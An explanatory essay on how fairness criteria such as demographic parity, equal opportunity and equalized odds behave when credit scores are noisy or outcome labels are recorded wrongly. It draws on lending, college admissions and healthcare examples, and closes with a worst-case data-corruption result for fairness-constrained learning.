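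| Criterion | Group visible? | Best rule | Error in a | Error in b | Overall error | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or demographic parity | Either | Accept all who pass | 0% | 20% | 10% | No change: the 10 qualified people in b who fail still get no loan |
| Equal opportunity | Yes | As above, but reject one in five who pass in a | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10 qualified people in a |
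| Equalized odds | Yes | As above, and also accept one in five who fail in a | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10 qualified people in a; the lender also makes 10 bad loans there |
| Equal opportunity or equalized odds | No | Lottery | 50% | 50% | 50% | With even chances, 25 qualified people in a and a net 15 in b |
| Counterfactual fairness | Either | Lottery | 50% | 50% | 50% | The same |

Van Rooyen proves the 10% figure for the rule with no criterion, the 50% figure for equalized odds with the group hidden, and the matching figures for the even test. The other results are extensions derived here from the definitions.

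A lottery harms group b as well. With even chances, a qualified person in group b has a 50% chance of a loan, down from 80%.

Real lenders do not count all mistakes equally. If a good loan earns 1 and a bad one loses 5, as in the original example, the highest profits are:

| Criterion | Group hidden | Group visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 |
| Demographic parity | 40 | 40 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 30 |
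| Equalized odds | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 0 | 0 |

Without a fairness constraint, a lender that can see the group would reject everyone in group b. Demographic parity makes it accept those who pass, which now costs the lender 10 and gives loans to 40 qualified people who would otherwise have been refused. Although demographic parity did not detect the unequal errors, here it helps the qualified people in group b more than either of the two stricter criteria.

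Each zero means the lender lends to nobody. Under equalized odds with the group visible, the lender could accept those who pass in group b and reverse one in five results in group a, which would produce 40 good loans and 10 bad ones in each group. That loses money whenever a bad loan costs more than four good ones earn. Jørgensen and colleagues reach a similar result in their admissions example, where the college would admit no students under counterfactual fairness, or under equalized odds if it must use simple grade cut-offs. They concede that admitting nobody might encourage colleges to collect better data, but do not consider it a serious answer to what a college should do with the data it has. That seems right, at least when the decision cannot wait.

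### Why more noise cannot help

Equalized odds can lead a lender to scramble accurate results. Even so, Van Rooyen proves that the lender cannot do better with noisy data than with accurate data, if the noise affects only what the lender observes.

Suppose one test is a noisy copy of another, meaning that randomly altering the cleaner result could produce the noisier one. A lender with the cleaner result can then imitate any rule based on the noisier one by adding the noise and following that rule. So the lender's best rule is at least as good as the best rule based on the noisier result. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality.

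Van Rooyen adds that the argument still works when the lender must obey a constraint, as long as the constraint depends only on the chance of acceptance for each combination of target and group. The imitation keeps each of these chances the same as under the original rule, so it complies if the original did. The argument covers demographic parity and equalized odds, whether exact or approximate. It does not cover counterfactual fairness as defined here, because that also depends on each person's test result.

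The condition on the noise matters. Suppose the lender cannot see the group, and the company that runs the test makes it less accurate for group a, so that it errs for one person in five in both groups. The lender can now satisfy equalized odds by accepting everyone who passes, which lowers its error from 50% to 20%. This does not contradict the theorem, because the lender could not have added the noise itself without knowing who was in group a. If the lender can see the group, it can add the noise, and its best error is 20% whether or not the company does.

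The theorem can also show that one test is not a noisy copy of another. If the even test were a noisy copy of the uneven one, the uneven test would do at least as well under equalized odds. Its error is 50%, against 10% for the even test, so the even test is not a noisy copy. A direct check confirms this. To imitate the even test, the lender would have to reverse one in ten of group a's results and, because the group is hidden, one in ten of group b's as well. The error in group b would then be 26% instead of 10%. The uneven test is not a noisy copy of the even one either, because adding noise could not remove the even test's errors in group a.

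When neither of two tests is a noisy copy of the other, van Rooyen bounds how much worse one can be than the other under a constraint. The calculation first degrades each result until no rule based on it could break the constraint, then measures how far one degraded test is from being a noisy copy of the other. When the group is hidden, the first step discards the uneven test's whole result. Van Rooyen does not know the least destructive ways to degrade a result for the standard fairness criteria, so the bound is hard to compute even in small examples.

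*Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (Nichani, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the theorem. The researchers added random noise to everyone's data, as institutions sometimes do to protect privacy, and used a measure of fairness close to equal opportunity. In one simulated case, the noise improved fairness at the same accuracy, which they call "free fairness". The better-measured group's data were tightly clustered, so the same amount of noise blurred them much faster than the other group's, and the gap between the groups shrank.

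A lender with the clean data could have added that noise itself, so by van Rooyen's theorem the noise cannot have improved on the best rule for the clean data. Nichani and colleagues trained only one simple type of classifier and varied a single setting to trace out the possible combinations of fairness and accuracy. This leaves out rules that randomise in the way equalized odds can require. The noise probably helped by supplying the randomness that those classifiers lacked.

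## Noisy scores and where to set the bar

Most lenders use a credit score with hundreds of possible values, so they can move the bar in small steps and could set a different one for each group. Suppose creditworthiness, or "quality", follows the same normal distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 1. Applicants are qualified if their quality is above 1, which is true of about 16% of each group. The lender sees only a score, which equals quality plus a random error that averages zero. The error has a variance of 0.25 in group a and 1 in group b, so a typical error is twice as large in group b.

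### Shrinking a score towards the average

People with high scores have usually had some luck, and luck plays a larger part where the errors are larger. A rational lender therefore moves each score towards the group's average before judging it. If quality has mean μ and variance η² in a group, and the error has variance σ², the best estimate for someone with score S is

E[quality | S] = λS + (1 − λ)μ, where λ = η²/(η² + σ²)

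The weight λ is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. The covariance is η² because the error is unrelated to quality. λ is 1/1.25 = 0.8 in group a and 1/2 = 0.5 in group b, so a score of 2 gives an estimated quality of 1.6 in group a and 1 in group b.

If all mistakes count equally, the lender should accept anyone whose estimated quality is above 1, because that is where the chance of being qualified passes 50%. This requires a score of 1.25 in group a and 2 in group b. The estimates have a variance of 0.8 in group a and 0.5 in group b, so the share of each group above the bar is

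- group a: P(Z > 1/√0.8) = 13.2%
- group b: P(Z > 1/√0.5) = 7.9%

where Z is a standard normal variable. Few people in group b can show that they are far from average, although just as many of them are.

A lender that ignores the group and accepts every raw score above 1 gets the opposite result. It accepts 18.6% of group a and 24.0% of group b, because the larger errors in group b's scores push more people of ordinary quality above 1. Yet it accepts 68% of the qualified people in group b, compared with 78% in group a.

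The two lenders also make different numbers of loans. Suppose the groups are equal in size and both lenders can fund 10.5% of all applicants, the share approved under the bar on estimated quality. The raw-score bar then rises to 1.58, and its selection rates become 7.9% in group a and 13.2% in group b, which are the rates under estimated quality with the groups swapped.

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) prove the general result in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. When quality has the same distribution in both groups and fewer than half the applicants can be accepted, ranking by raw score under-selects the well-measured group, and ranking by estimated quality under-selects the noisier one. Both disparities reverse when more than half can be accepted. With a bar at −1, for example, shrinking towards the average helps people, and the lender that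 uses estimated quality accepts 87% of group a and 92% of group b.

### An old idea about wages

The economist Edmund Phelps used this reasoning in 1972 to explain racial gaps in pay. In his model, employers pay workers according to their expected productivity, which they estimate from a signal that is noisier for one race. Among workers with equally strong signals, those from the group with the noisier signal earn less. Economists call this statistical discrimination, because the disadvantage comes from valid inference and requires no dislike of the group.

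Shrinking also raises the pay of workers with weak signals, so if both groups are equally productive on average, their average pay is the same. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain made this objection in 1977, and suggested that employers who dislike risk might pay the noisier group less. A bar can put the noisier group at a disadvantage even if employers don't dislike risk. Everyone below the bar gets nothing, so the gains from shrinking at the bottom do not offset the losses at the top.

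Patty and Penn distinguish Phelps's approach from models in the tradition of Kenneth Arrow, in which the groups start identical and employers' beliefs create the differences. The calculations here also take quality as fixed. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022) show in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* that the under-selected group can change when candidates can choose how hard to work.

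### What each criterion does to the two bars

The table keeps the number of loans at 10.5% of applicants and compares the rules.

| Rule | Score bar, a | Score bar, b | Accepted, a | Accepted, b | Qualified people accepted, a | Qualified people accepted, b | Average quality of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated quality | 1.25 | 2.00 | 13% | 8% | 64% | 33% | 1.40 |
| Raw score | 1.58 | 1.58 | 8% | 13% | 44% | 47% | 1.34 |
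| Demographic parity | 1.40 | 1.77 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 55% | 41% | 1.39 |
| Equal opportunity | 1.55 | 1.61 | 8% | 13% | 46% | 46% | 1.35 |
| Equalized odds | 1.77, after adding noise | 1.77 | 10.5% | 10.5% | 41% | 41% | 1.22 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Lottery | Lottery | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0 |

Under demographic parity, a qualified person in group b is still less likely to get a loan than one in group a. The lender accepts equal numbers from each group, but 39% of those it accepts in group b are unqualified people whose scores were too high by chance, compared with 17% in group a. Those people take loans that would otherwise have gone to qualified members of their own group.

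Whether parity lowers the average quality of borrowers depends on how the lender chose them before. Switching from estimated quality to parity lowers the average slightly, from 1.40 to 1.39, while switching from raw scores raises it from 1.34 to 1.39. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, prove that parity always improves on raw scores in a model like this one, where the groups differ only in noise. Parity cannot improve on estimated quality, which already makes the best use of the data. A regulator who wants to know how parity would affect borrower quality should therefore first find out which of these rules the lender follows.

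Under equal opportunity, the two groups' bars are almost the same, and group b gets more loans than group a, which breaks parity. The pass-or-fail test exaggerated the difficulty of meeting equal opportunity without seeing the group, because the lender had to hold a lottery. With these continuous scores, a single bar at about 1.45 accepts 52% of qualified people in each group, although the lender needs enough money to lend to 12.6% of applicants.

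No useful pair of bars satisfies equalized odds, because at any given false positive rate the lender accepts more of the qualified people in the group with the cleaner score. The lender can comply by adding random noise of variance 0.75 to group a's scores, which makes both groups' scores equally noisy. The outcome for group b is then the same as under parity, but the share of qualified people accepted in group a falls from 55% to 41%.

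For counterfactual fairness, suppose each person carries a fixed error that is twice as large in group b as it would be in group a. A woman who scored 2 in group b would probably have scored about 1.5 in group a, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Under the parity bars she is certain to get a loan, but in group a she would have had only a 61% chance. Adjusting the bars cannot fix this, because a person with any given score in one group could have had any score in the other. The averaging argument from the pass-or-fail test applies again, so only a lottery satisfies counterfactual fairness.

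The law limits these choices too. As Patty and Penn explain, US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, such as using a different bar for women, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule produces unequal results. Most of the rules in the table need different bars for the two groups. Zhu (2025), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, proposes giving everyone the same fixed blend of the group-specific estimates. In this example, that means a single bar on the raw score. A lender can still shrink scores without knowing the applicant's group if it can see why a score is unreliable, for instance because the credit file covers only one loan.

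### Credit scores in the US mortgage market

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) provides the best evidence that real scores are noisier for some groups. Blattner and Nelson linked the credit files of 50 million US consumers to property and lender records and studied mortgage applications from 2009 to 2016. The credit score was the widely used VantageScore 3.0.

Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan over the next two years. This is a rough substitute, because only 35% of the approved applicants who fell behind on their mortgage had also fallen that far behind on another loan.

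The AUC measures the score's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. Random ranking would give 50%. The AUC was 86.3% for non-minority applicants and 80.5% for minority applicants. It was 86.8% for higher-income applicants and 78.7% for the poorest quarter.

To find out how this affects approvals, Blattner and Nelson fitted a model much like the one above, with normally distributed quality and errors and a second signal for everything else the lender knows. To measure how good that information was, they used US regulators' periodic exams of banks' lending in poorer areas. Shortly before an exam, banks lend more, and the extra borrowers are people who would otherwise have just missed out. These borrowers should default much more often than the average borrower if banks' information is good, but only about as often if it is worthless.

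The estimated errors had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for non-minority applicants. But the spread of true risk was also large. Putting the estimates into the shrinkage formula gives a λ of 0.98 for non-minority applicants and 0.87 for minority applicants, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.8 and 0.5 in the example.

Lenders approved 54.5% of non-minority applicants and 37.4% of minority applicants. In the model, making the credit score equally precise raises the minority rate to 45.4% and cuts the gap from 17.1 to 9.1 points, so noise accounts for a little under half of it. For low-income applicants, the gap falls only from 17.8 to 17.0 points. According to the paper's abstract, equal precision removes about half of the disparities for disadvantaged groups, but this overstates the effect on low-income approvals. The low-income estimates are also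 less certain, because the exams had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether a better model would remove the noise. They trained separate models for each group, and also gave the smaller group more weight in training, but neither step did much to narrow the gap in accuracy. They conclude that the problem lies in the credit files. The AUC is 72% for people with one or two accounts and 85% for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants are about twice as likely to have only one or two. Differences in what the files contain account for 46% of the accuracy gap by minority status and 53% of the gap by income.

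Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic. Using Experian credit files for a million US households from 2004 to 2015, they compared a conventional score with a machine-learning model that used the same kind of information. The average AUC was about 85% for the conventional score and 91% for the model, with the largest improvements for young, low-income and minority borrowers. The files included borrowers' ZIP codes but not their race.

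Their results are closer to Blattner and Nelson's than their claim of a contradiction suggests. Blattner and Nelson's best machine-learning model also beat the conventional score, by 6.6 points for minority applicants and 5.8 for others, which narrowed the gap between the groups only from 5.5 to 4.7 points. Better models seem to help everyone, and the worse-measured group slightly more, but they leave most of the gap in place.

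US mortgage rules have changed since these data were collected. The National Taxpayers Union's *Federal Watchdog Overrides Fannie and Freddie Overruns Taxpayer Protections on Credit Scoring*, a critical piece from a campaign group, describes a policy that lets lenders choose which credit score to submit when they sell a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored buyers. Automated underwriting has also dropped its minimum credit score. The group fears that lenders will pick whichever score hides more risk. In the example above, the higher of two scores with independent errors would be too high by an average of 0.28 in group a and 0.56 in group b. Averaging the two scores would reduce the noise without adding bias.

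### Adding or dropping a test

Suppose the lender buys a second score whose errors have a variance of 1 in both groups and are independent of the first score's errors. Precision is 1 divided by the error variance, and the two scores' precisions add, so total precision rises from 4 to 5 in group a and from 1 to 2 in group b. Because quality has a variance of 1, λ = P/(P + 1), where P is total precision. λ therefore rises from 0.80 to 0.83 in group a and from 0.50 to 0.67 in group b.

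With the bar still at an estimated quality of 1, the selection rate rises from 13.2% to 13.7% in group a and from 7.9% to 11.0% in group b. The share of qualified people accepted rises from 64% to 68% in group a and from 33% to 50% in group b. None of the fairness criteria could raise this share in both groups. Imposing demographic parity or equal opportunity on selection by estimated quality helped qualified people in group b only by rejecting more qualified people in group a. If group b's errors became as small as group a's, a single bar would satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds.

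*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) applies this reasoning to US colleges. Admissions officers may learn more from the grades and recommendation letters of applicants from schools they know well, which tend to serve privileged students. A test that is equally precise for everyone then adds the most information about the other applicants. If everyone can take the test, dropping it lowers the average ability of admitted students in both groups. It also lowers the share admitted from the disadvantaged group, unless the test is sufficiently more precise for privileged students.

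Some colleges have reported evidence for this. A University of California task force found in 2020 that test scores predicted results better for under-represented students than for others. MIT brought back its test requirement in 2022, saying scores helped it identify disadvantaged students who were ready for its courses. The University of California nevertheless stopped considering the SAT and ACT after a lawsuit.

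The case against requiring a test is that some good applicants never take it. In the example, the second score raises group b's selection rate by a factor of 1.4, so if fewer than 71% of the group can take the test, requiring it reduces the number accepted from the group. Garg and colleagues cite research finding that for every ten poor students who score as ready for college, another five would do so but take neither the SAT nor the ACT, which means only two-thirds of such students take a test. If only two-thirds of group b could take the test, requiring it would lower the number accepted from the group.

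In simulations based on student records from the University of Texas at Austin, Garg and colleagues also found plausible settings in which dropping the test improved the admitted class's ability, its diversity and fairness between equally able students, and others in which it made all three worse. The 2026 version adds competition between colleges. If only the more popular college requires a test, some middling applicants will skip it and take a safe place elsewhere, and the popular college can end up with the less able class.

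Affirmative action is a poor substitute for the missing information, because a college that reserves more places for group b still has to use the same noisy files to choose who gets them.

### Where better measurement stops helping

Some of the noise may come from future events, such as a job loss, that even a complete credit file cannot show. In Blattner and Nelson's data, the part of the accuracy gap that file contents could not explain was concentrated among people with no past defaults. One possible reason is that minority and low-income workers have less stable earnings.

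The missing records may also result from earlier refusals. People who cannot borrow do not build a credit history, so their scores stay noisy and lenders keep turning them down. A constraint might help here in a way that a better formula cannot, because lending to more people in group b today would give them fuller files later.

More precise scores do not always bring a group more loans either. With a bar at −1, reducing the noise in group b's scores to the level of group a's would lower group b's selection rate from 92% to 87%, because the lender would spot more bad risks. Something similar happened to low-income applicants in Blattner and Nelson's model. With more precise scores, the share of approved applicants who should have been rejected fell from 9.9% to 5.5%, but the share of rejected applicants who should have been approved rose from 6.2% to 8.6%.

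Finally, the groups may differ in quality as well as in how noisy their scores are. In Blattner and Nelson's estimates, minority applicants had a higher average risk of default, and more than half of the approval gap remained after the scores became equally precise. When base rates differ, a more accurate score worsens the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds.

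## When the outcome or the features are recorded wrongly

So far the lender has known exactly who repaid. Suppose instead that the repayment records contain errors, and that the test is wrong for one person in five in each group. Half of each group is qualified, and the lender accepts everyone who passes. It accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds.

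The records are accurate for group a, but they list 20% of the qualified people in group b as unqualified, perhaps because a debt collector failed to pass on their payments. If these errors strike at random, the counts for 100 people in group b are:

| Group b | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Truly unqualified | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Recorded as qualified | 32 | 8 | 80% |
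| Recorded as unqualified | 18 | 42 | 30% |

The selection rate is 50% whichever label we use, because it depends only on the decisions. The true positive rate is also correct, because the errors mislabel the same share of accepted and rejected qualified people. But the false positive rate appears to be 30% instead of 20%, because 8 of the 18 accepted people labelled unqualified are actually qualified.

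Now suppose a regulator enforces equalized odds using these records. The lender cannot lower group b's apparent false positive rate without also rejecting more qualified people there. According to the records, its best option is to make worse decisions in group a, rejecting 3% of those who pass and accepting 13% of those who fail. Both groups then have an apparent true positive rate of 80% and an apparent false positive rate of 30%. But the real false positive rate is now 30% in group a and 20% in group b, so the regulator has created an inequality that did not exist before. Group a gets 55 loans to group b's 50, and the lender makes five more bad loans than before.

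A formula from Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, covers the general case. If T and F are a group's real true and false positive rates, the rates measured on the records are

measured true positive rate = P(Y = 1 | L = 1) T + P(Y = 0 | L = 1) F

measured false positive rate = P(Y = 0 | L = 0) F + P(Y = 1 | L = 0) T

In the example, everyone recorded as qualified is qualified, so the first line gives T. One in six of those recorded as unqualified is actually qualified, so the second gives 5/6 × 20% + 1/6 × 80% = 30%. If the file instead listed 20% of the unqualified people in group a as qualified, group a's true positive rate would appear to be 70%, but its measured false positive rate would be correct.

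The formula assumes that, among people with the same true target, the errors are unrelated to the test result. Suppose the record-keeper had relied on the same test, and the 10 qualified people it missed in group b were exactly those who failed the test. The lender would have accepted all 40 people recorded as qualified, so its true positive rate of 80% would appear to be 100%.

### Which criteria survive which errors

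Liao and Naghizadeh extend this reasoning to a firm that sets a threshold on a score. In their model, the chance γ(x) that someone with score x is qualified is never higher in group b than in group a, which makes b the disadvantaged group. The firm finds its best thresholds using faulty data, then applies them to correctly measured people. The table shows whether each criterion, when imposed on the faulty data, holds for those people.

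| Fault in the file | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses some qualified people in b: γ becomes βγ | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Over-credits some unqualified people in a: γ becomes (1 − β)γ + β | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| Wrong scores for qualified people in b | Generally fails | Generally fails | Holds |
| Wrong scores for unqualified people in b | Generally fails | Holds | Generally fails |

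In the first row, β is the share of qualified people who are recorded correctly. In the second, it is the share of unqualified people whose qualifications are overstated. Equalized odds requires both error rates to match across groups, so any of these faults can undermine it.

A criterion can hold and still produce a bad result. Under demographic parity, the firm's best bars θ satisfy

nₐγₐ(θₐ) + n_bγ_b(θ_b) = u₋/(u₊ + u₋)

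where nₐ and n_b are the groups' shares of the population. The applicants who only just clear the bars must, on average, be exactly worth accepting. If the file understates γ in group b, these applicants look worse than they are, and the firm raises the bar for both groups. (Liao and Naghizadeh state that over-crediting group a also raises both bars, but for demographic parity this equation implies that the bars fall.)

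Errors in one group's records can stop a lender from lending to either group. The original uneven test never errs in group a. If a good loan earns 1 and a bad one loses 5, a lender with correct records under demographic parity accepts everyone who passes and earns 40. But if the records wrongly show 20% of the qualified people in group b as unqualified, only 82 of the 100 people who pass seem to be good risks. The lender expects to earn 82 and lose 90, so it lends to nobody. Demographic parity holds, with a selection rate of zero in each group, but 50 qualified people in group a lose their loans because of errors in group b's records. The lender also stops lending under equal opportunity.

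Liao and Naghizadeh see an advantage in tying the groups together like this. Without a fairness criterion, errors about group b do not change the decisions in group a, so a firm with few customers in group b has little reason to correct them. With a criterion, the firm has more reason to correct them because it loses business in both groups.

The effect of errors in the input depends on when they occur. In the earlier sections the test was as noisy for new applicants as for past ones. Here the scores on file are wrong, but new applicants get correct ones. In Liao and Naghizadeh's simulation, scores have a standard deviation of 10 and average 70 for qualified people and 50 for unqualified people, and the file understates the average for qualified people in group b. Suppose it shows 63. A lender that wants to accept 84% of the qualified people in each group will set a bar of 60 for group a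 and 53 for group b. But new qualified applicants in group b average 70, so the lender accepts 96% of them. It also accepts 38% of the unqualified people in group b, compared with 16% in group a. The error makes group b look worse on file but gets its members more loans. If the new scores were too low in the same way, the bar of 53 would accept the intended 84% of qualified people in group b.

### Tests on credit and income data

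Liao and Naghizadeh tested these predictions on three datasets. One contains FICO credit scores, from 300 to 850, with the share of people at each score who repaid. They compared Black borrowers, who were 12% of the population and had a repayment rate of 34%, with White borrowers, who were 88% and had a repayment rate of 76%. They set the loss on a bad loan at ten times the gain on a good one. They then lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers, found the best rules for the altered data, and applied those rules to the original data.

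Demographic parity and equal opportunity continued to hold. When the lender had to equalise false positive rates, the real gap in those rates grew to about 4 percentage points, from less than 1 with correct data. Without a fairness criterion, the lender would have excluded every Black borrower even at fairly low levels of error, and all the criteria prevented that. The cutoffs rose less under equal opportunity than under demographic parity, so the lender lost less money. Equalized odds also seemed to hold, but Liao and Naghizadeh attribute this to the particular data, in which most of the criterion's effect came from its requirement on true positive rates.

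The other two datasets are Adult, for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and German, for predicting whether someone is a good credit risk. The disadvantaged groups were women and people under 30. The researchers flipped labels in the training data, trained models under each criterion, and fitted a straight line relating the share of labels flipped to the resulting real unfairness. The table gives the change in the gap, in percentage points, for each extra 10% of labels flipped.

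| Criterion imposed | Adult: qualified women missed | German: qualified under-30s missed | Adult: unqualified men over-credited | German: unqualified over-30s over-credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.07 | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Equal true positive rates | 0.19 | 0.68 | 5.44 | 0.07 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.59 | 1.87 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Equalized odds | 0.56 | 1.31 | 5.75 | 1.66 |

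Demographic parity barely changed, as predicted. The equal true positive rates criterion was surprisingly robust to over-crediting in the German data. Unqualified people over 30 make up only 15% of that dataset, compared with 44% for qualified people over 30, so there were few labels to flip. The true positive rates also started at 92% and 85%, so they had little room to rise.

In these experiments, models trained under a fairness criterion were sometimes more accurate on the original labels than models trained without one. Liao and Naghizadeh suggest that the criterion stops a model from fitting the false labels too closely. With FICO scores and severe label errors, a lender that equalised false positive rates could earn more than one with no criterion. All three datasets probably contain label errors of their own, but the researchers had to treat the original labels as correct.

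When labels are missed, a model satisfies equal opportunity only if someone imposes it as a constraint. In experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, wrong labels mainly harmed the disadvantaged group's true positive rate. When 20% of that group's labels were wrong, leaving the group out of the training data produced a smaller gap in true positive rates than including it. Errors that fall evenly on everyone seem much less harmful. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites research in which models were robust to random label errors but not to modest amounts of systematic error.

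### How a fairness criterion can correct the records

Blum and Stangl (2019) explain in *Recovering from Biased Data* how a fairness constraint can make decisions more accurate. The even test described earlier errs for one person in five in both groups. Suppose that all mistakes count equally and that the file misses half of the qualified people in group b. Of the 50 people in group b who pass the test, 40 are qualified, but the file shows only 20, fewer than half. A lender with no fairness constraint therefore rejects all of group b. It makes 70 mistakes in 200 decisions, 50 of them in group b.

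Under equal opportunity, a lender that rejects everyone in group b must also reject everyone in group a. Group a's records are accurate, and they show that rejecting everyone in that group would cause many errors. In the recorded data, rejecting everyone in both groups produces 75 errors, and accepting everyone who passes produces 55. The lender therefore accepts everyone who passes, which is also the best rule in reality, where it produces 40 errors.

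Let η be the share of people the test gets wrong, r the share of the population in group b, and ν the share of qualified people in group b whom the file misses. If these missed labels are the only fault, Blum and Stangl's condition for recovering the best rule simplifies to

ν < (1 − 2η) / (2r(1 − η))

With η = 0.2 and groups of equal size, equal opportunity works until 75% of the qualified people in group b are recorded as unqualified. Without a fairness criterion, the lender starts rejecting the whole group when that share reaches 37.5%. The next table gives the real error rate over both groups.

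| Qualified people in b whom the file misses | No criterion | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 35% | 20% | 25% |
| 80% | 35% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the criteria do more harm than good. Group b's records are so bad that the lender prefers to reject everyone in both groups, whereas without a criterion it would have served group a. This cannot happen if the group with accurate records is large enough. When group b is at most a third of the population and the test errs for less than a quarter of people, equal opportunity recovers the best rule unless all the labels are wrong.

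Equalized odds cannot recover the best rule, because that rule appears to violate equalized odds. In the middle row, equalized odds still works better than using no criterion, but it leaves false positive rates of 40% in group a and 20% in group b.

Blum and Stangl also dismiss demographic parity, which seems too harsh because their counterexample involves missing people rather than wrong labels. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of the qualified people in group b are missing from the data. A perfect rule then selects half of group a but only one-third of the recorded members of group b. If everyone is in the data and only the labels are wrong, the selection rates are correct. Sharma and Deshpande derive the exact condition for demographic parity, and for label errors alone it reduces to the same inequality as for equal opportunity.

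These results depend on the strong assumption that both groups have the same base rate and that the test is equally accurate for each. The best rule is then already fair, so enforcing the criterion only has to return the lender to that rule. With the original test, which was not equally accurate for the two groups, enforcing equal opportunity raised the error from 10% to 15% even though every label was correct.

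A lender that assumes equal base rates could also correct the file. In the example with half the labels missing, it would see 25 qualified people in group b and 50 in group a, and could count each recorded success in group b three times, so that successes and failures balance as they do in group a. Blum and Stangl prove that this reweighting works when label error is the only fault. It can fail if people are also missing from the file. Suppose a quarter of group b is qualified, but the file records half of those people as unqualified and omits two-thirds of the people who are truly unqualified. Exactly a quarter of those in the file still appear qualified, so the lender sees nothing to correct. In such cases, the lender can still find the best rule by requiring equal opportunity.

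Errors may also accumulate. If each new file loses a further 20% of the qualified people in group b, a lender with no fairness criterion will reject the whole group from the third file onwards. A lender that enforces equal opportunity will keep lending to the group until the seventh file, when it stops lending to anyone. Sharma and Deshpande study this kind of repeated bias. For files from which people also disappear, they bound the number of rounds after which equal opportunity can still recover the best rule.

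A lender can impose a fairness criterion by altering the data before training, constraining the training, or adjusting the finished model's cutoffs. In theory, all three lead to the same best rule. But Sharma (2026), in *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions*, found that widely used methods gave different results in simulations with varying amounts of data bias, and that some failed to reduce unfairness.

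Deleting suspicious labels can also introduce error that differs between groups. In a study of models that predict credit default, *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) found that a filter designed to remove doubtful labels also removed genuine defaults, at different rates for different income levels.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

The health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used future cost as its label for illness. This label misses ill people in the disadvantaged group who get little care, so it resembles the case in which equal opportunity still holds. But the errors depend on access to care rather than occurring at random, and a model can learn to predict who lacks access.

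Suppose 50 of every 100 patients in each group are ill. In group a, all 50 will have high costs. In group b, only 40 will, because the other 10 have trouble getting to a doctor. A program that predicted costs perfectly would select 50 patients from group a and 40 from group b. It satisfies equalized odds when high costs are the outcome, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups. But if the outcome is illness, its true positive rate is 100% in group a and 80% in group b.

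Neither improving the program's predictions nor enforcing equalized odds on cost data would close this gap, because the program treats how much care people use as a measure of how much they need. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the program would have passed the usual checks of whether a measure is valid, because cost is easy to measure and reliably indicates how much care people use.

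A demographic parity check would at least detect a problem here, because the selection rates are 50% and 40%. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) points out that label errors cannot hide this gap. But parity is a poor way to allocate care if one group is sicker. If 60 people in group b were ill, selecting 50 from each group would still leave 10 of them without help. Whether equal selection rates are the right remedy for label errors depends on what caused them.

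*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that Obermeyer and colleagues studied a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. The maker's check on national data makes it unlikely that the result was peculiar to that hospital, but provides little evidence about other programs. The bias was reduced by using a better label rather than by imposing a fairness criterion.

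### An adversary with a small share of the data

Accidental errors follow some pattern, which a lender may hope to model. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, consider the worst case, in which an adversary knows the lender's method and can replace a share α of the records with anything. The lender must satisfy its fairness criterion on the corrupted data, and may randomize some decisions. Blum and colleagues ask how much accuracy the lender can lose on real applicants.

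| Criterion | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Proportional to α |
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalized odds | A constant, however small α is |

The constant loss comes from an attack on a very small group. Suppose a file covers 9,900 people in group a and 100 in group b, half of each group is qualified, and the inputs perfectly reveal which people are qualified. For each person in group b, the adversary adds a copy with the opposite label. This takes 100 false records, about 1% of the file. The inputs no longer distinguish qualified from unqualified people in group b, so any rule has equal true and false positive rates there. Equalized odds requires the same two rates in group a, even though its records are correct. The lender can therefore do no better than chance in group a, and gets about half of its 9,900 decisions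 there wrong.

The smaller the group, the fewer false records the adversary needs, so α can be as close to zero as we like. Relaxing the criterion to let the groups' rates differ by 5 percentage points reduces the error in group a only from 50% to 45%.

The other criteria withstand this attack because they do not tie both of group a's error rates to group b's. Under equal opportunity, the lender can accept every qualified person in group a and everyone in group b, making 50 bad loans. Under demographic parity, it can accept the qualified half of group a and a random half of group b, making about 50 mistakes.

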